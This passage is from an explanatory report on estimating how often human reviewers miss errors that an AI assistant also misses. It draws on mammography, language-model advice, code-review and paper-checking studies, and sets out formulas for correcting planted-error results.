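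When the first reader was wrong, the second readers' odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI rather than a human. They also did better when they knew who the first reader was. These results contradict the idea that people always defer to machines. The second readers had seen figures on the AI's accuracy, and Sossavi and colleagues suggest that knowing about its many false alarms made them sceptical.

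The advantage came mainly from correcting those false alarms. Counting AI and human first readers together, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms, or 49%, but only 20 of 52 missed cancers. They missed the other 32, a conditional miss rate of 62%. When the first reader had caught the cancer, they missed only 13 of 316, or 4%. The first reader was the AI in all 13 of those cases, so the second readers' scepticism also led them to miss cancers.

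The published table combines AI and human first readers, so the 62% may not hold for cancers that the AI missed. The AI missed only eight of the 95 cancers in the study, so even a separate rate for those would be very uncertain. Every second reader also saw a first reader's marks, so the experiment can't show whether second readers missed the same cancers because they were hard for both readers to detect or because the second readers relied on the marks.

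### Studies of language models

No published study appears to report how often expert reviewers who work with a current language model miss the errors that the model missed. Taib and colleagues tested experts with a commercial AI, but that AI read images. The closest experiments on language models used other kinds of reviewers or tasks.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people without specialist knowledge four difficult questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants answered alone, then discussed the question with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, before giving a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's initial answer was right for three of each person's four and wrong for the fourth.

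On the questions that GPT-3.5 initially got wrong, 72 participants reached the right answer and 120 did not. If a wrong final answer counts as a miss, the conditional miss rate was 62.5% (interval 55% to 69%). This rate looks worse than it is, because someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would be wrong half the time. However, in 20 of the 72 successes the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so these participants did not have to overrule it.

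Comparing participants' answers before and after the conversation shows the model's influence. On average, talking to GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds participants gave its initial answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Participants could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still moved them toward the wrong answer. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model had got wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

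More time and access to the internet didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones.

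Recchia and colleagues note that people can do better when they know things the model doesn't. Their participants had little such knowledge, but an aviation engineer who checks code for fuel reserves has a lot, so the 62.5% is a poor guide to how experts would perform. The 78% in Shi and colleagues' study of people who judged questions with help from Gemini is a poor guide too, because the raters were not specialists in most of the subjects either.

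Recent evidence also comes from real code reviews, where the reviewers do know the work. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied changes to the files that tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project. They collected 1,962 concerns from past reviews and checked that each was valid. They then had three AI tools, running on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, review the same changes with access to the whole project. The tools raised only 1.3–3.9% of the concerns.

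This suggests that experienced developers can catch many problems that current assistants miss, at least in files written in ordinary language, where no automatic test can show that an instruction is wrong. Some of the concerns were matters of judgement, such as whether a rule was needed, so not every miss was an overlooked error. Yang and colleagues started from concerns that a reviewer had already raised, so their results can't show what share of the tools' misses the developers would catch.

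## How far the result carries over to natural errors

A company needs to know how often its reviewers miss the errors its own staff make. The miss rate for planted errors can differ from this rate because the planted errors occur in the wrong proportions, because they are easier or harder to notice than natural errors of the same kind, or because some natural errors are of a kind that nobody thought to plant. Experimenters can correct for wrong proportions if they can estimate the natural mix, but they can't calculate a miss rate for a kind of error that the study left out.

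### Correcting for the wrong error mix

In Strigini and colleagues' invented example of cancer screening, difficult cases make up 20% of the cancers in a trial but only 10% of those in ordinary screening. With the same miss rates for each kind of case, 1,000 cancers give these results:

| | Cancers | Software misses | Reviewer misses too | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trial, easy** | 800 | 56 | 10 | 18% |
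| **Trial, difficult** | 200 | 82 | 74 | 90% |
| **Trial, all** | 1,000 | 138 | 84 | 61% |
| **Field, easy** | 900 | 63 | 11 | 18% |
| **Field, difficult** | 100 | 41 | 37 | 90% |
| **Field, all** | 1,000 | 104 | 48 | 46% |

The conditional miss rate falls from 61% to 46% in the field because difficult cancers make up a smaller share of what the software misses, not because the software or the reviewer is any better.

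The general correction follows from the table. For each kind of error, let *f* be its share of natural errors, *a* the assistant's miss rate and *c* the reviewer's conditional miss rate. Then:

*conditional miss rate = sum of (f × a × c) ÷ sum of (f × a)*

The numerator is the joint miss rate, and the denominator is the assistant's overall miss rate. Each kind of error therefore counts in proportion to its share of the assistant's misses, *f* × *a*, rather than how common it is.

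Reviewers' miss rates for easy and difficult cancers should be weighted by each kind's share of the software's misses. Weighting them by how common each kind is in the field gives 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 90%, or 25%, which is just over half the correct figure. Frequency weighting would be right if the software missed both kinds equally often, but it misses difficult cancers about six times as often as easy ones, so the 10% of cancers that are difficult account for 39% of its misses. The joint miss rate is also too low, because multiplying the software's miss rate of 10.4% by 25% gives 2.6%, when the true figure is 4.8%. Frequency weighting gives too low an answer whenever the kinds that the assistant misses most are also the ones that reviewers miss most.

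### Inferring the natural mix from what an assistant finds

The correction needs an estimate of *f*, and the available estimates usually come from errors that somebody has found. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) built a GPT-5 checker and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. Of the mistakes it reported, 54% were in mathematics or formulas. But a checker that is good at spotting mathematical mistakes will report many of them even if they are not especially common.

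Litvak suggests correcting for this by dividing the number of natural errors found of each kind by the assistant's catch rate for that kind. If an assistant catches only 10% of some kind, there are presumably ten times as many as it finds. Bianchi and colleagues' results make it possible to try this out, because they also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers and measured the checker's catch rate for each kind. The last column below follows from the other two:

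| Kind of mistake | Share of the checker's reports | Catch rate on planted mistakes | Estimated share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics and formulas** | 54.0% | 66.7% | 50% |
| **Text** | 31.4% | 55.9% | 35% |
| **Tables and figures** | 9.3% | 61.9% | 9% |
| **Cross-references** | 5.3% | 53.8% | 6% |

The correction is small here because the catch rates are similar. It is accurate only if the checker catches natural mistakes of each kind as often as planted ones, and if false alarms are equally common in every kind.

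The method becomes unreliable when the catch rate is low. Suppose an assistant catches one of ten planted errors of some kind and finds five natural ones. Litvak's rule gives an estimate of 50 natural errors. But the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 2% to 40%, so the number could be from 12 to 280. Each false alarm mistaken for a natural error of that kind would also add ten to the estimate.

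When the assistant catches nothing, the rule gives no answer. If natural papers contain omissions like the seven that no system caught in Litvak's study, the systems will presumably miss those too, and the estimate is 0 ÷ 0. The data would be the same whether there were ten such omissions or ten thousand. Litvak concedes that the proposal fails here and probably won't work yet. Code review has a similar problem. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, four of the five models caught none of the performance bugs, which make a program slow. The fifth caught 4.5%, so each bug it found would have to represent about 22.

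The frequency *f* of a kind of error matters most when the assistant misses every error of that kind, because the weight *f* × *a*, where *a* is the share the assistant misses, is then largest for a given *f*. Experimenters need to estimate the natural mix of errors without relying on the assistant. They could have people read a random sample of work in full, though even those readers will overlook some errors.

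### Natural errors that are harder than planted ones of the same kind

Getting the mix right helps only if the rates for each kind are the same for natural errors as for planted ones. Strigini and colleagues say this is guaranteed if two things are true of each kind. The assistant is equally likely to fail on every case, and the reviewer has one chance of failing that is the same for every case when the assistant succeeds, and one that is the same for every case when it fails. They add that weaker conditions can be enough, but that it will often be hard to tell with confidence whether they hold.

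Suppose the experimenters in the 200-error example label all the planted errors "calculation errors" and don't notice that 50 are hard and 150 easy. They would report a conditional miss rate of 70% for calculation errors. If only a tenth of natural calculation errors are hard, the real rate is 57%, and if half are hard, it is 76%. Reweighting by kind would not reveal the problem, because the list has only one kind.

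Even a narrow, well-defined kind of error can be much harder to catch in one field than in another. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in what papers say about the work they cite. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of these errors in astrophysics papers but nearly 60% in machine-learning papers. They suggest this is because models know the machine-learning literature better. Different AI models planted the errors in the two fields, which may also explain part of the gap. A company therefore can't safely use a rate for citation errors from a study of a different field.

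Software engineers have studied artificial errors for decades, because they often grade a set of tests by how many *mutants* it detects. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small automatic change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) reviews conflicting results. In 2005, Andrews and colleagues found that, in a program of about 5,000 lines with 38 real faults, tests detected mutants and real faults at similar rates, but faults planted by hand were much harder to detect than real ones. Namin and Kakarla later used the same program and faults but found only a weak relationship between the detection rates for mutants and real faults.

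Just and colleagues (2014) used a much larger set of 357 real faults from five Java projects, and found that test sets that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults. However, they did not account for the size of each test set, and larger sets usually detect more of both. When Papadakis and colleagues compared sets of the same size, the correlation became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults. The sets that detected the most mutants still detected significantly more real faults than randomly chosen sets of the same size. Mutants therefore seem useful for improving tests, but less useful for predicting how many real faults the tests will detect.

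A planted-error study needs more than a correlation between catch rates on planted and natural errors. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of planted errors and 45% of natural ones, while another catches 80% and 40%. The planted errors rank the reviewers correctly but overstate both catch rates by a factor of two. Tests also find faults by running a program, whereas reviewers read it. A reversed comparison sign might be obvious to a reader even if few tests expose it, so the research on mutants doesn't show how much planted and natural catch rates differ for human reviewers.

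For AI reviewers, Mahmud's comparison of planted and natural bugs in the same chip designs is more direct. Ten of the 12 models missed more of the natural bugs than of the planted ones. A company that relied on the planted bugs would estimate the number of missed bugs facing its reviewers at only a third of the true number. The planted bugs did not distort the false-alarm rate, because both comparisons used the same correct designs. But Mahmud tested no human reviewers, so it is unknown whether the natural bugs that the models missed would also be harder for people to find.

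Many other studies include both planted and natural errors but measure different things on each. For example, Bianchi and colleagues' checker caught 60% of the planted mistakes. For natural mistakes, the researchers examined 316 that the checker had reported and confirmed 263 (83%). Nobody searched those papers for mistakes the checker had missed, so its catch rate on natural mistakes is unknown and can't be compared with the 60%.

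Another approach is to ask experts whether the planted errors look natural. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) did this with 100 programs containing planted bugs and 100 from an older collection, and found no evidence that experts could tell them apart. This is weaker support than it seems, because the paper describes the older collection as synthetic, so the experts may have been comparing two sets of artificial bugs. The older collection's bugs were also individually easier for AI models to fix, which suggests that errors can look equally natural but differ in difficulty.

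Planting each kind of error at several levels of subtlety and reporting a rate for each level is therefore safer, as Zubeldia and colleagues did for AI reviewers. Most systems caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. If the conditional miss rate is 40% for blatant calculation errors and 85% for subtle ones, a reader who doesn't know how subtle natural errors are can at least see how much the rate depends on subtlety. The levels are not comparable between kinds of error, though, because, as Zubeldia and colleagues warn, a "subtle" mathematical error and a "subtle" citation error may not be equally hard to detect.

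### Kinds of error that nobody planted

Zubeldia and colleagues planted their errors by editing the text from which a paper is typeset, and none of their four types concerned the content of images. But errors involving images, such as duplicated figures, dominate SPOT, a collection of natural errors in scientific papers, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026). Reweighting can't correct for this difference, because it multiplies the frequency of each kind of error by the rates measured for that kind, and Zubeldia and colleagues measured none for duplicated figures.

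Planting errors in code automatically leaves similar gaps. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 144 real faults with 32,002 mutants, which are copies of a program with a small automatic change. Even with 31 types of change, only about half of the faults had a closely matching mutant. Changing one symbol can't reproduce a mistake such as choosing the wrong algorithm.

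Experimenters can still report a range. Let *u* be the share of natural errors that belong to kinds nobody planted, and *J* the joint miss rate for the planted kinds, after reweighting. In the best case, the assistant or the reviewer catches every unplanted error, and in the worst case, all of them get past both:

*lowest joint miss rate = (1 − u) × J*

*highest joint miss rate = (1 − u) × J + u*

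The conditional miss rate has a range too. Let *M* be the assistant's miss rate on the planted kinds. The range is widest if the assistant misses every unplanted error, because then the reviewer's results on all of them count. The limits are:

*lowest conditional miss rate = (1 − u) × J ÷ ((1 − u) × M + u)*

*highest conditional miss rate = ((1 − u) × J + u) ÷ ((1 − u) × M + u)*

With the field figures from the screening example, *J* is 4.8% and *M* is 10.4%:

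| Share of natural errors of unplanted kinds | Joint miss rate | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 4.8% | 46% |
| **5%** | 4.6–9.6% | 31–64% |
| **10%** | 4.3–14.3% | 22–74% |
| **20%** | 3.9–23.9% | 14–84% |

If a tenth of natural errors are of kinds the experimenters didn't plant, the joint miss rate could be three times the measured one. The conditional miss rate is even less certain, because a good assistant misses few errors of the planted kinds, so a small number of errors of other kinds can make up half of everything it misses. These ranges leave out chance variation, which experimenters can include by putting the lower end of the interval for *J* into the formula for the lowest joint miss rate and the upper end into the formula for the highest.

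A planted-error study cannot measure *u*, the share of natural errors that fit none of the planted kinds. Experimenters can get a rough estimate by sorting the natural errors in past records. If 20 of 200 recorded errors fit none of the planted kinds, 10% is a reasonable starting point. It is probably too low, because a kind of error that everyone overlooks would not appear in the records. The next study should include any recorded kind that the experimenters had not thought of.

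### Checking against natural errors

The most direct check is to wait for missed errors to cause trouble. When a bug is found after release, the company can look up whether the assistant had flagged it, as long as it saved the output. Suppose in one year reviewers caught 40 natural bugs that the assistant had missed, and another 10 that both had missed were found after release. The conditional miss rate is then at least 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. If those 10 are only a third of the bugs that both missed, the true rate is 30 ÷ 70, or about 43%.

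The 20% is a lower limit only if all 10 bugs were already in the code during the review. A later change to another part of the program can break code that was correct when the reviewer approved it. Waiting for failures also never reveals bugs that don't cause a traceable one.

Retractions and corrections do the same job for scientific papers. SPOT, introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), includes only errors that the papers' authors acknowledged or that a retraction notice described. Google's researchers selected 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught more than half. These errors are natural, but somebody eventually noticed all of them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* also warns that the papers may contain other errors that no author's note mentions.

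### Cancers that appear between screenings

Some women whose screening mammograms looked normal develop cancer before their next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers and can recheck the earlier mammogram for signs of the disease. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) mixed 31 of these earlier mammograms with 89 from healthy women. Nineteen radiologists read them without software, and again one or two weeks later with the software's marks.

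The software marked only about half of these missed cancers, whereas in an earlier study it had marked 94% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening. A hospital that tested it only on cancers radiologists had caught would have greatly overestimated how well it finds the ones they miss.

The results also give a conditional miss rate for natural errors. For the 16 cancers that the software did not mark, radiologists reported a suspicion in 77 of 304 readings without the software and in 31 of 304 with it, so they missed 75% without it and 90% with it. The 15-point difference suggests that they relied on the software, although the reading without it always came first.

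This effect is absent from the study's main result, in which the software raised the number of correct readings from 190 to 248 out of 589. Ciatto and colleagues assumed that radiologists would never withdraw a suspicion just because the software had not marked the place, since the manufacturer did not intend the software to be used that way. They therefore counted all 77 earlier suspicions as catches in the second round too. If they had counted only the 31 that the radiologists reported, the total would have been at most 202, and most of the improvement would have disappeared.

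The 90% is not a fair estimate for cancers in general. A radiologist had already missed each of these cancers once, so they were probably harder than average to detect. In 20 of the 31, the earlier mammogram showed only slight signs that are easier to see once the reader knows where the cancer is. Ciatto and colleagues also expect about 62% of interval cancers to have left no visible sign, and they excluded those from the test. A hospital that counted every interval cancer as a reviewer's miss would blame its radiologists for many cancers that nobody could have seen. It would also fail to count any missed cancer that grew too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening.

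### Panels that re-examine finished work

An expert panel can identify errors before they cause harm. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews. An AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and another human reviewer raised 26%.

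The panel judged existing criticisms, so it could confirm problems that only people or only an AI had noticed, but it couldn't count problems that neither had raised. The natural mistakes in Bianchi and colleagues' study have the same limitation. The checker found mistakes that remained in papers after peer review. These belong in cell B of the table, which is for errors that the assistant caught and the reviewers missed or let through, but calculating the conditional miss rate requires cells C and D.

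To fill cell D, a panel would have to search all of a random sample of approved work without seeing the assistant's output or the reviewer's comments. The experimenters could then check which of the errors the panel found had been missed by both the assistant and the reviewer. The sample should be random because work that has already aroused suspicion will contain more errors. Even then, the panel may miss the same hard errors as the assistant and the reviewer, so this method also tends to underestimate the joint miss rate.

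If one of these checks misses some of the escaped errors, it should underestimate the conditional miss rate. If its estimate is still higher than the planted-error estimate, the planted errors were probably too easy or left out an important kind of error. If its estimate is lower, the planted errors may have been too hard, or the check may have missed many errors.

### Why the estimate expires

A conditional miss rate describes one version of an assistant, one group of reviewers and one mix of errors. The assistant may change without the company deciding to change it. Litvak notes that several model names in the study refer to whatever version the provider currently offers, and that the two commercial reviewing tools give no version number. The date of a run may be the only record of which version produced the output.

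Models can also get better at finding errors quickly. According to Google's paper, the best catch rate was 21% when SPOT appeared in 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught more than 50% about a year later. The older figure may cover a wider range of errors, including those in images, so the real improvement may be smaller. But an estimate based on the older models would reveal little about which errors the newer one misses.

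Experimenters can cheaply test a new version of the assistant on the same planted errors, provided those have stayed secret. Litvak paid about 30 cents per paper for a review by GPT-5.5. If the new version misses different errors, the experimenters can put its miss rates into the reweighting formula. The result is only provisional, because the formula still uses the reviewer's rates measured with the old version.

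Those rates can also change as reviewers grow complacent or learn to recognise the tool's failures. Strigini and colleagues therefore trust their model only for small changes to the tool. The company needs a new round of reviews with people after a major upgrade, or if it hires less experienced reviewers, gives reviewers less time, or starts showing them the assistant's output before they have read the work.

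The errors themselves also change. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. If reviewers and their tools miss the same share as before, more mistakes now get through in each paper. If programmers start using AI to write code, the number and kinds of bugs may change, so a company would need to estimate the mix of natural errors again even if its assistant and reviewers had stayed the same.
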